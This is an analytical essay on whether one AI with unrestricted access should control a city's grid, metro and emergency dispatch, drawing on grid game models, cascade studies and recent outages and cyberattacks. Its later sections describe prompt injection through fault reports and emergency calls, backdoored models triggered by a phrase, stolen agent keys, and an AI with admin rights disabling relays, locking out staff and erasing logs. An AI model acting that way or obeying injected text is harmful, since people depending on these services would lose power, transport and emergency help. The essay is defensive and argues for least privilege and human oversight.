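The gains came from the customers' side of the electricity meter. In the underlying study, *The use of AI for improving energy security* (2024), van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side was effective, though they warned that their method may have missed an effect. They also found that combining several AI applications would not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

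None of this tests a single AI controller, so it cannot refute the idea, but it does weaken one argument for it. The largest benefit in RAND's estimates comes from thousands of small permissions, such as letting a program turn down the heating in an office block within a range the tenants accept. Being able to reprogram a substation would not add to that benefit.

### A game between operators, some with AI

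If AI spreads anyway, the realistic alternative to one central AI may be many separate ones working for competing companies. The RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explored what could happen to a grid in that situation.

The players in their model are power generators and load aggregators, companies that buy electricity for groups of consumers and can vary how much they take. Generators choose how much to produce and aggregators choose how much to consume. Each tries to maximise its own payoff, but all of them pay a heavy penalty when production and consumption do not match. The researchers judge the whole grid by a single score:

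welfare = benefits to aggregators − costs to generators − λ × |power needed − power produced|

The number λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the model disconnects some operators at random to simulate communication failures and picks one operator to reconsider its choice. That operator usually, but not always, picks its best option. Its chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(T × payoff), so a higher T means fewer mistakes. If an operator has two options with payoffs of 2 and 0, it picks the better one 88% of the time when T = 1 and 99.8% of the time when T = 3.

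Tapia and colleagues gave some operators "AI" and tested four advantages separately: a wider choice of actions, more frequent turns, a more reliable connection and a higher T. They varied the number of adopters of each operator type from one to twelve and ran each set-up 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run.

Only the wider choice of actions caused problems. Operators without AI could consider only small changes to their current actions, while those with AI could consider every option. When few operators had AI, welfare rose towards its best level and stayed fairly steady. When more had it, welfare rose faster, but a growing number of runs then fell to a much worse equilibrium. The researchers had seen the same outcome when they reran the original version of the game, in which every operator has the full range of choices, and no run that reached this equilibrium recovered.

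The operators without AI seem to have kept the grid steady because none of them could do much harm in one turn. One good move can repair a 20 MW mistake by a cautious operator. But if a generator with AI wrongly drops its output by 200 MW on a balanced grid, and the next operators can each change by only 20 MW, the repair takes ten good moves. Somebody may make another mistake in the meantime, and some of the next operators may be of the wrong type to help.

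#### Two ways to read the result

Supporters of central control can point to the price of anarchy, game theorists' term for the gap between the result that self-interested players reach and the best result available to all of them. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the grid might recover if a central authority could make several players move at once. If ten operators each add 20 MW at the same time, they correct the 200 MW mistake in one step.

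The same result also supports limiting AI, which is closer to what the researchers recommend. They suggest restricting the range of actions AI can take, using it in less critical places or keeping human oversight. When they restricted the AI operators to small changes but left their other advantages in place, the slide to the bad equilibrium disappeared.

Tight limits on every operator avoided the worst outcome but gave up much of the welfare achieved with a few unrestricted ones. On the model's scale, where the best welfare is near 0, the bad equilibrium was at about −4.5 million. The grid settled at about −970,000 when every operator was limited to small changes, and averaged about −15,000 with only a few unrestricted AI operators. This is some of the better evidence for the claim that limits waste an AI's advantage. The researchers think looser limits might do at least as well as the few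 unrestricted operators, but they did not test this.

They did not test a central authority either. The first reading assumes that a central controller could repair the damage, but that controller would presumably have the widest range of actions of all. The model can't show what would happen if the controller made the bad move.

Tapia and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. They used one decision-making algorithm and say others might behave differently. The model has no overloaded lines or failing substations, so it cannot produce a cascading failure. Its "AI" is an operator with a longer list of options and the same tendency to occasionally pick a bad one, which oversimplifies the systems a utility would buy in 2026. The paper gives good reason to study large groups of AI operators before they come into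 use, but it is weak evidence for any particular way of governing them.

#### Herding and collusion

Other problems could arise even if every AI did its own job well. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, describes four possible patterns in a grid full of AI agents: herding among trading agents, tacit collusion on prices, chaotic markets, and communication among the agents that nobody designed. These patterns come from scenarios and existing research, and the study did not measure how often any of them happens.

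If 10,000 home batteries use similar forecasts and all start charging at 5 kilowatts when the price drops at 2 a.m., this herding suddenly adds 50 megawatts of demand. A central AI could spread the charging out, but so could a rule that makes each battery wait a random number of minutes, which requires no central controller.

Preventing collusion is a weaker argument for the proposal. Separate agents collude when they learn to keep prices high together without an explicit agreement. A single AI running all the power stations would have nobody to collude with, but only because it would already control the whole supply, so the public would still need a way to stop whoever ran it from charging too much.

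### From coordination to unlimited rights

The complaint that safeguards waste the AI's advantage applies very differently to approvals, revocability and limits, the three things that unimpeded access removes.

ERCOT's operators had nine minutes to act in 2021. Three control rooms that each took two minutes to approve a plan would have used up six of them, which is too slow for actions this urgent. But engineers already avoid this delay by approving some actions in advance. Texas reserves at least a quarter of its load for automatic cuts. If the frequency falls to a set level, relays disconnect customers without further approval. The relays cannot change that level or disconnect circuits outside the plan. An AI could have the same kind of authority over a larger set of actions, acting without approval each time but still within fixed limits.

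Being able to revoke the AI's access has almost no downside while the AI is working well, because an unused off switch does not slow its commands. A supporter could object that nervous officials might switch the AI off at the worst moment. They might, which is a reason to decide carefully who holds the switch and when they may use it.

Limits on the AI's access do rule out some good plans. The table lists the smallest set of access rights that would plausibly deliver each gain described so far.

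| Gain | Rights that would deliver it | What is lost without unlimited rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not cutting power to gas compressors | Shared, up-to-date lists of critical sites | Nothing, if the lists are right |
| Better order of repairs | Shared plans, agreed priorities and someone to settle disputes | Some time, and a somewhat worse plan |
| Lower and smoother demand | Commands to buildings and appliances within set ranges | Very little |
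| Stopping a fall in frequency | Automatic actions that engineers approve in advance | Responses that nobody thought to approve |
| Adapting to an emergency that makes the limits themselves wrong | Administrative access, or an engineer who can change the limit quickly | Minutes or hours, and possibly the service |

Most of the benefit is in the first four rows, but getting it would still take work. Companies would have to keep the lists current and share data they may regard as commercially sensitive, and a list that is a year out of date could send a power cut to the wrong place. An AI with only read access could help a great deal by comparing records across networks and flagging a compressor station that no one had registered, which would have been valuable in Texas.

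Supporters of full access have their best case in the last row. The relay in the earlier example disconnects a power line at 1,000 amperes, but on a freezing night the wires shed heat faster and might safely carry more. Engineers can plan for that by letting the AI raise the setting to, say, 1,150 amperes when the air is cold enough. If an emergency requires 1,200 amperes and the line could safely carry it, the AI must still either cut off customers who could have kept their power or wake an engineer. Supporters also cite defence against cyberattacks that move at machine speed, where waiting for a person might allow more damage.

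We don't know how often such cases occur, and it is hard to tell during an emergency whether a limit has stopped being useful. In Texas, for example, utilities had to protect critical sites and reserve circuits for the automatic cuts. That left too few circuits to rotate the blackouts properly, and some people stayed in the cold for days. Utilities eventually used some of the reserved circuits. An AI with administrative access could have released all of them and shared the cuts more fairly. But releasing them all would also have removed the grid's last automatic protection against collapse, in a week when its frequency had already brought it within minutes of one.

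## Would a single controller make failures rarer or larger?

A single controller could make failures both rarer and larger. Suppose a city's grid, metro and emergency dispatch each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, and a failure in one doesn't affect the others. An AI that takes over all three has only a 0.1% chance of failing in any year, but when it fails, all three services stop.

| | Three separate operators | One AI controller |
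|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure in a year | 1% for each service | 0.1% for all three at once |
| Expected service failures a year | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 |
| Chance of losing all three in a year | 0.01³ = 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The AI cuts the expected number of failures by 90% but makes a joint failure a thousand times more likely. It is the better choice unless a joint failure is more than about 30 times as bad as a single one. If losing one service does 1 unit of harm, separate operators cause about 0.03 units of expected harm a year. The AI causes the same amount if losing everything at once does 30 units of harm, because 0.001 × 30 = 0.03.

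A single controller's failure could well be severe, because it could disable several services at once. When a power cut strands a metro train in a tunnel, the passengers rely on a working dispatch centre. If dispatch is down too, an outage that would have been an inconvenience can kill people. The harm also grows with the length of the outage, and the staff who would normally help another service would be busy with their own.

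### Services that already depend on each other

The million-to-one figure assumes that the three services fail independently, which they don't. The metro runs on electricity, and the dispatch centre needs either the grid or a working backup generator.

Suppose that every grid failure stops the metro, and that the dispatch centre's backup power fails in one blackout out of ten. The chance of losing all three is then 1% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000, the same as with the AI. If the backup power failed in only one blackout out of a hundred, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, and the AI would make a joint failure ten times more likely instead of a thousand times.

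Dependence between services therefore weakens the objection to central control. But the AI's advantage also shrinks under realistic assumptions. In the table, the AI prevents nine failures out of ten, whatever their cause, but a controller can do little about frozen pipes or fallen trees. If half of each service's failures have causes like these, they add 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 expected failures a year under either arrangement. The AI's total becomes 0.018, so it prevents 40% of failures rather than 90%.

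### Cascades and common causes

A cascading failure spreads because each loss overloads or disables the next part. Suppose three parallel power lines each carry 700 amperes into a city, and a relay disconnects each line at 1,000 amperes. If a tree brings down one line, its current moves to the other two, which then carry 1,050 amperes each. Their relays disconnect them, as designed, and the city loses power.

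Grid operators guard against this with a rule called N-1, which requires a network of N parts to keep running after losing any one of them. To meet it, the operator in the example must keep each line below about 667 amperes, leaving a third of the line's capacity unused. After one line fails, the other two can be almost full, so the operator must quickly reduce the load or reroute power to prepare for another loss. North American rules at the time of the 2003 blackout allowed 30 minutes for this.

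In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several systems at once because they share a component, without any chain of overloads. If all three relays run the same faulty software, they might disconnect all three lines in the same second, however little current is flowing. Keeping the lines below 667 amperes does not protect against this, because that rule covers only the loss of one part at a time.

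If one AI controls everything, every service depends on it. Applying N-1 to the AI would mean that the city must be able to run without it, which requires a manual fallback or another controller. That only covers an AI that stops. An AI that keeps running and sends wrong commands is harder to deal with, because a backup that starts only when the AI stops will never start. Independent safety systems can block some wrong commands, provided the AI cannot change their settings.

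### A model of interdependent networks

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) presents the best-known mathematical model of how failures spread between networks. Its motivating example was Italy's blackout of September 2003, in which failing power stations disabled communication equipment that the grid's control system needed, and more power stations then failed.

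In the model, each power station depends on one communication node, and that node depends on the same power station. A node works only if its partner works and it still has a connection to the largest surviving piece of its own network. A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random.
2. Their communication partners fail.
3. The communication network breaks into pieces, and everything outside the largest piece fails.
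4. The power stations that depended on those nodes fail, which breaks up the power network further.
5. The process repeats until nothing else fails.

For random networks whose nodes have k links on average, a single network holds together if more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. Two networks that depend on each other completely need about 2.46/k of their nodes to survive. With four links per node, the single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, and the linked pair only about 39%. A single network shrinks gradually as the damage increases, while the linked pair goes abruptly from mostly working to nothing once the damage passes the threshold.

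The model's rules make components fail when real ones could keep working. A hospital cut off from the main grid can run on its own generator, and a communication mast has batteries. The model also can't represent how an electrical fault overloads distant power lines, because its rule only covers neighbouring nodes.

In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) tested how much these simplifications matter. They modelled the power flows themselves and let the communication network help operators respond to overloads. In all but the most extreme case, closer links between the two networks made the grid less vulnerable, the reverse of the earlier result. They concluded that connecting networks can make them more robust if designers limit how failures can pass between them.

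Together, the two models are reasonable evidence for connecting networks carefully. Neither includes a controller that makes mistakes, so they can't establish how much authority a controller should have.

### Five large failures

Real failures are evidence against both arrangements. In this table, "fragmentation" means that separate operators could not see enough or coordinate well enough, and "centralisation" means that many users relied on one shared component.

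| Event | What went wrong | Counts mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Operators did not notice that lines were failing | Fragmentation |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | One faulty file reached millions of computers | Centralisation |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Badly matched equipment let voltage rise too fast for people to respond | Fragmentation |
| Microsoft 365 outage, November 2026 | Servers with the same defect froze one after another | Centralisation |
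| US air traffic ground stop, November 2026 | Messages flooded a shared network | Centralisation |

### North America, 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of electricity demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost to the country range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The task force concluded that the blackout could have been prevented.

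The blackout started in Ohio, where the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, stalled at 14:14 without any sign to the operators. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was overloaded. Their power moved to smaller lines, which then began to fail. Another major line disconnected just before 16:06, and within about six minutes the failures had spread across the north-east and into Ontario.

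The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) traced the alarm fault to a bug in about four million lines of code. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force identified four groups of causes for the blackout: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate support from the regional organisations that oversee reliability.

That last group is the best evidence against fragmentation. MISO oversaw FirstEnergy's region, but for most of the three hours before 15:34 its software could not estimate the condition of the grid. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, attributes this to human error and to the loss of a line in Ohio that a different organisation, PJM, oversaw. An AI with up-to-date data from both regions would have had a better chance of noticing the danger.

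Noticing the problem in time could have prevented the wider blackout. The investigators calculated that it would have been enough to cut off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the demand that eventually went dark, before the last major line failed. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to make that cut but didn't know it was needed.

Better information would not have got the trees trimmed, though. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) blames decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, not just a failed alarm program or a tree. The governments' investigators wanted compulsory reliability rules with substantial penalties. A central controller could also break such rules, so someone would need to enforce them on it too.

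### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 began with too much voltage. If the voltage rises too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage. Equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which is the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing any work.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence:

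| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each one that disconnected pushed the voltage higher and caused more to disconnect. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first disconnection. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, in Europe's most severe blackout for more than 20 years.

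The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators began to disconnect. Many generators' protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff switched them by hand. About 58% of that capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

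These causes are arguments against fragmentation and slow manual control. The parts of the grid did not work well together, and 24 seconds was too short for any control room to confer. Earlier that day, operators had calmed oscillations in the grid using steps that the French and Spanish operators had agreed beforehand, but those steps raised the voltage. An AI that tracked both the oscillations and the voltage might have reconnected the reactors well before 12:32.

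However, the remedies do not require a single controller. ENTSO-E (2026) recommends closer coordination and data exchange, better monitoring and stronger operating practices, using existing technology. A power plant that automatically absorbs more reactive power when its own voltage rises can respond within the 24 seconds without outside instructions.

The blackout also shows the danger of relying on a defence designed for a different problem. Automatic systems cut off customers in both countries, as designed, but they were built for a shortage of power and could not stop a rise in voltage. Separate national operators had failed to prevent the collapse, but the grid's ability to split apart kept it from spreading. Except for a small area of southern France that was affected very briefly, the rest of Europe's grid had no disturbance.

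### The CrowdStrike update, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its security software, which watches for attacks on customers' computers. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all those running Windows. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, financial companies and government offices. Gulf News (2026) noted that the outages showed how many organisations depended on a few providers.

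The main technical account is CrowdStrike's own root-cause analysis. The new file required the software to check 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it accessed memory it should not have. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read that value.

CrowdStrike's software ran in the core of Windows, where it had the access it needed to catch attackers, so the bug crashed the whole computer. In an ordinary program, it would have crashed only that program. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many computers were crashing each time they started and could not download the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand.

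This is the closest of the five cases to an AI with administrative access. The provider was probably better at security than most of its customers would have been on their own, and it may well have prevented many smaller failures. But its one mistake reached airlines and hospitals on the same morning, and its level of access determined how much damage that mistake did.

### The outages of November 2026

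Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026. Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks* lists outages at Microsoft, the air traffic control network, the payroll company Workday, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the National Security Agency. IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'* counted 13 reported faults, nine of which the organisations confirmed. JPMorgan Chase attributed its fault to a software bug, Apple to an internal update and the National Security Agency to routine maintenance. Officials found no evidence of an attack or a common cause.

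The affected organisations may still have been under a shared strain. In Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026), Senator Mark Warner said AI-discovered security flaws had put governments and companies under "enormous pressure" to install fixes. The US director of national intelligence also said that organisations were patching and upgrading at the same time. If hurried changes contributed, organisations with no technical connection could have become more likely to fail in the same week. That would be another departure from the opening table's assumption that failures are independent, though nobody has shown that hurried changes caused these outages.

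#### Microsoft 365

Microsoft's email and office services went down for nearly 24 hours on 12 November. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain, hospitals cancelled some operations, and some staff went back to paper records.

The servers that direct traffic to these services had a hidden defect that made them freeze under heavy load. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three ordinary conditions that exposed it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its daily peak. The company says its systems would normally have handled all three at once.

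The system's protection against failure then spread the problem by automatically sending each frozen server's traffic to the others. If 100 servers share traffic equally and 14 are out of service, each of the other 86 carries about 16% more than usual. If another 20 freeze, the remaining 66 each carry about 52% more than usual, which makes them more likely to freeze too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American servers had stopped responding, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

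Microsoft had installed the change gradually over several weeks, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that load tests missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, and the problem was worse on newer hardware. A gradual rollout would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error, which crashed computers immediately, but Microsoft's rollout missed a defect that appeared only under unusual load. An update to a city's AI could likewise work well all summer and then fail under the load of the coldest night of the year.

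Microsoft owns the whole system behind Outlook and can reconfigure any part of it, yet it plans to divide the system further in response to the outage. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists smaller failure zones and separate pools of server capacity among the remedies.

#### The air traffic ground stop

On 13 November a failure led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt nearly all departures in the United States for about five hours. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*.

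The trouble began during a routine replacement of old copper wire in Arkansas. A newly installed device flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and older equipment became unstable. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that this affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, though some radar and radio links kept working.

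L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blames the fault on an incompatibility between two types of router, but the device's maker says it worked as the installer had configured it. WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress* notes that technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without problems, and that the fault affected both primary and backup lines.

Each centre had its own controllers, but dividing the staff by region gave little protection because the centres relied on the same network. An AI would need data from every control room it managed, and a fault in the network carrying that data could cut off its information on several services at once, even if the AI was working perfectly.

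### Would backup copies of the AI help?

Running several copies of the AI in different places protects against a fire in one data centre or a broken machine, but much less against a flaw in the AI itself, because every copy has the same flaw.

In 2003, the server running FirstEnergy's stalled alarm software failed. The system moved the software to a backup server without clearing the stall, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

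Reliability engineers estimate the effect of shared flaws with a simple formula. If each copy fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures comes from causes that hit every copy, then for n copies:

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose a city runs three copies of its AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. If the copies fail independently, all three will fail in the same year about once in a billion years. If 20% of failures come from a cause that disables every copy, all three will fail together about once in 5,000 years. Adding a hundred more copies would barely change that figure, because the shared cause would disable them too. Nobody knows what share of failures would have a shared cause in an AI that runs infrastructure. It could be much higher than 20%, since copies of one model that receive the same misleading data will tend to make the same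 mistake.

Having the copies vote can filter out occasional errors, because AI models often give slightly different answers to the same question. It will not correct a mistake that most of the copies make.

Using different AI models should lower β, but probably not by as much as one would hope. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 350 AI models, found a similar pattern. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different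 companies had built them.

A backup that is far less capable than the AI can still be more useful than another copy of it, as long as the backup fails for different reasons. Suppose the city keeps one AI, with a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and a simple manual fallback that fails one time in ten when staff need it. The chance of losing both in a year is 0.1% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000, which is half the risk with three copies of the AI. This holds only if the AI's mistakes cannot disable the fallback, but an AI with administrative access to all three services could disable it by changing a single setting.

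## What could an attacker do with an AI that controls everything?

An attacker who could steer the AI could do anything the AI is allowed to do. With unrestricted access, that would include raising the thresholds on the grid's relays, removing the metro's speed limits and deleting the accounts of the people who might intervene.

When a command reaches a substation, the controller there may check whether the sender's account has permission to give it, but it cannot check who is using the account or why. Attackers exploited this in Ukraine in 2015, when they cut off power through the utilities' own control software.

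An attacker who controls the grid, the metro and emergency dispatch can also wait to disable all three until a freezing evening when the dispatch centre's generator is out for repair. Random faults are unlikely to hit all three at such a time.

### Stolen keys and corrupted updates

An AI agent identifies itself to other software with a secret key, which works much like a password. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers can steal these keys when organisations protect them poorly, share them between agents or never change them. A thief can then send commands without having to fool the AI. Other systems accept the commands as the AI's own, and the logs record them under its name. Software that watches for unusual behaviour may not help much, because almost any command would look normal coming from an AI that runs everything.

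A corrupted update changes the AI itself. Thapa and colleagues describe backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and which appear only under certain conditions. A model with a backdoor could run the grid well for a year, then open every switch when a particular phrase appeared in a maintenance report. It would pass any test that did not include the phrase. Unlike CrowdStrike's accidental fault, which was apparent immediately, a deliberate fault could stay hidden until the attacker chose to trigger it.

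### Instructions hidden in what the AI reads

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI will read. Most agents are built on a language model, which receives its instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, so an attacker who can get text to the AI doesn't need a password. ASD's ACSC describes a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

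An AI running a city would read a lot of text from strangers. Contractors file fault reports, suppliers send manuals, and the emergency line has to accept calls from anyone. A caller could read out a sentence meant for the AI rather than the dispatcher.

Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and filters catch some of the rest, but attackers can keep trying. If only one attempt in 1,000 works and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

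### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is a new form of an old problem that the programmer Norm Hardy named in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a case from a commercial computing service. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the folder where it kept statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A user without permission to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

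The compiler used its own access rights on behalf of someone who lacked them, without anyone having broken into it.

ASD's ACSC describes a modern version, in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Staff take longer to notice because the activity appears in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work.

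In the invented city, a lift contractor can file a maintenance report with the metro but has no access to the grid. If one AI reads the report and also administers the grid, an instruction hidden in the report could cause the AI to change a relay's settings. Anyone who can send text to one service becomes a possible route into every service the AI controls. If the metro had a separate AI, the hidden instruction could reach only the metro's controls.

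### A grid assistant misled by altered documents

Thapa and colleagues work through a scenario of this kind. A grid operator installs an outside supplier's assistant to help with faults and maintenance. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, or an update to the model, before it reaches the operator.

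During an emergency, the assistant then recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, who is short of time and information and tired of alarms, accepts the recommendation because it seems to follow procedure. The action may change protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools reuse the same wrong information, which delays the response.

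The assistant in this scenario can only give advice, but that advice can still cause harm because a hurried human check is a weak defence. Administrative access would remove even that check, and the AI could make the change itself at every substation whose manual the attacker had altered.

It is uncertain how far the damage would then spread. Thapa and colleagues surveyed 226 sources, of which 157 dealt with new abilities to attack or defend and only 23 with how AI failures spread from one system to another.

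### Least privilege

The standard defence is to give every program and user only the rights the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described this principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) and compared it to the military rule of "need to know". The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a right.

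The principle of least privilege applies to trusted programs as much as to suspect ones. Hardy's compiler was trustworthy, but it had no need to write to the billing file, and denying it that access would have saved the bills.

In the earlier example, a relay disconnects a power line at 1,000 amperes. What an attacker gains by steering the AI depends on the AI's rights over that line:

| The AI's right | What the attacker could do | What still limits the damage |
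|---|---|---|
| Read data | Learn where the grid is weak | The attacker needs another way to act |
| Advise | Recommend a harmful switching action | An operator may refuse, and the relay still works |
| Operate within limits | Cut off customers | The relay still works, and staff can revoke the AI's access |
| Change the limits | Disable the relay, lock out staff and erase the logs | Only equipment that nobody can reconfigure over the network |

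Least privilege does not prevent the attack, and the case in the third row could still cut power to a district. But staff can reconnect customers within hours, whereas a transformer that burned out because its relay was disabled might take months to replace.

Restricting the breadth of an AI's access also helps. Suppose each of the city's three services uses ten outside sources of documents, and an attacker has a 1% chance each year of using a given source to take over the AI that reads it.

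| | One AI per service | One AI for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Sources that put a given service at risk | 10 | 30 |
| Chance in a year of losing control of that service | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% | 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% |
| Chance in a year of losing control of all three | About 1 in 1,100 | 26% |

The single AI would have to be about three times harder to trick just to keep each service as safe as before, and about 340 times harder to make losing the services together as unlikely as before.

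The 1 in 1,100 figure is too optimistic, because an attacker who fooled one AI would try the same trick on the others, and it might work on all of them if they were built on the same model. With separate access rights, the attacker still has to succeed three times instead of once.

Operators can also limit when an AI has access. If it needs to change relay settings for two hours a month and has the right to do so only during those hours, a thief with its key can misuse that right only about 0.3% of the time. The thief could wait for those hours, but waiting would give defenders more time to notice the theft.

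### Attacks on Polish energy sites

Attackers already seek administrative access to infrastructure. On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, they struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only aim was destruction.

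The wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids but kept generating. The attackers ruined controllers at the farms by loading corrupted software onto them. Some of the controllers could check whether new software was genuine, but none of them had the check turned on. In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays.

Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, as security guidance recommends. This did not stop the attackers, because they had administrator rights on the device that enforced the divisions. CERT Polska notes that an administrator could have reconfigured the device to open every segment, even if no existing account had that much access. An AI with administrative access could do the same, as could anyone who controlled it.

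Companies in the industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to get in and the computer survived.

At the large heating plant, the attackers gained accounts that let them move freely through the company's network. Suspicious activity there had started months before. They tried to wipe the company's data, but its security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes another attack that month, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment, but staff reacted quickly and the heating stayed on.

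CERT Polska linked the attackers to Russia's Federal Security Service. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security companies ESET and Dragos believed with moderate confidence that a different group was responsible.

Fragmentation limited the damage an attacker could do in Poland, but it also made the sites easier to attack. Losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid, and Polish grid companies usually require such sites to use a restricted type of connection, which makes it harder for an attacker to get from a farm into the grid company's network. However, dozens of small, unstaffed sites with factory-set passwords were easy targets. A central owner could have made every site change its passwords, and an AI with permission only to inspect the sites' settings could have reported that they were unchanged.

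### Water utilities and refrigerators

In late July 2026, attackers hit American water utilities by taking over small industrial computers that were connected directly to the internet. They changed the passwords, and the utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states, including some that caused flooding or a loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* later put the number of states at 12 or more.

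A cyberattack targeted water systems in multiple states, including about 30 systems in Minnesota, according to Lyngaas (2026), *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states*. Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. Nobody had reported contamination by the end of July. American officials treated Iran as a suspect but had not formally blamed it.

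The attacks were simple. On 22 July, five days before the first incidents the FBI counted, CISA (2026) and its partners had updated a public alert about Iran-affiliated attacks on the same general type of equipment. The FBI and EPA also found that outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so a method that worked on one customer could work on another. One AI model installed at many utilities would give attackers the same opportunity on a larger scale.

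Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that in October, hackers turned up the temperature overnight in refrigerators at about 700 French shops and other retail sites, spoiling food worth millions of dollars. They also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, with "moderate effects". In Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*, the security engineer Kevin Tellier said that managing such equipment centrally cuts costs but creates single points of failure. He was talking about these systems in general, not about how the attackers got in.

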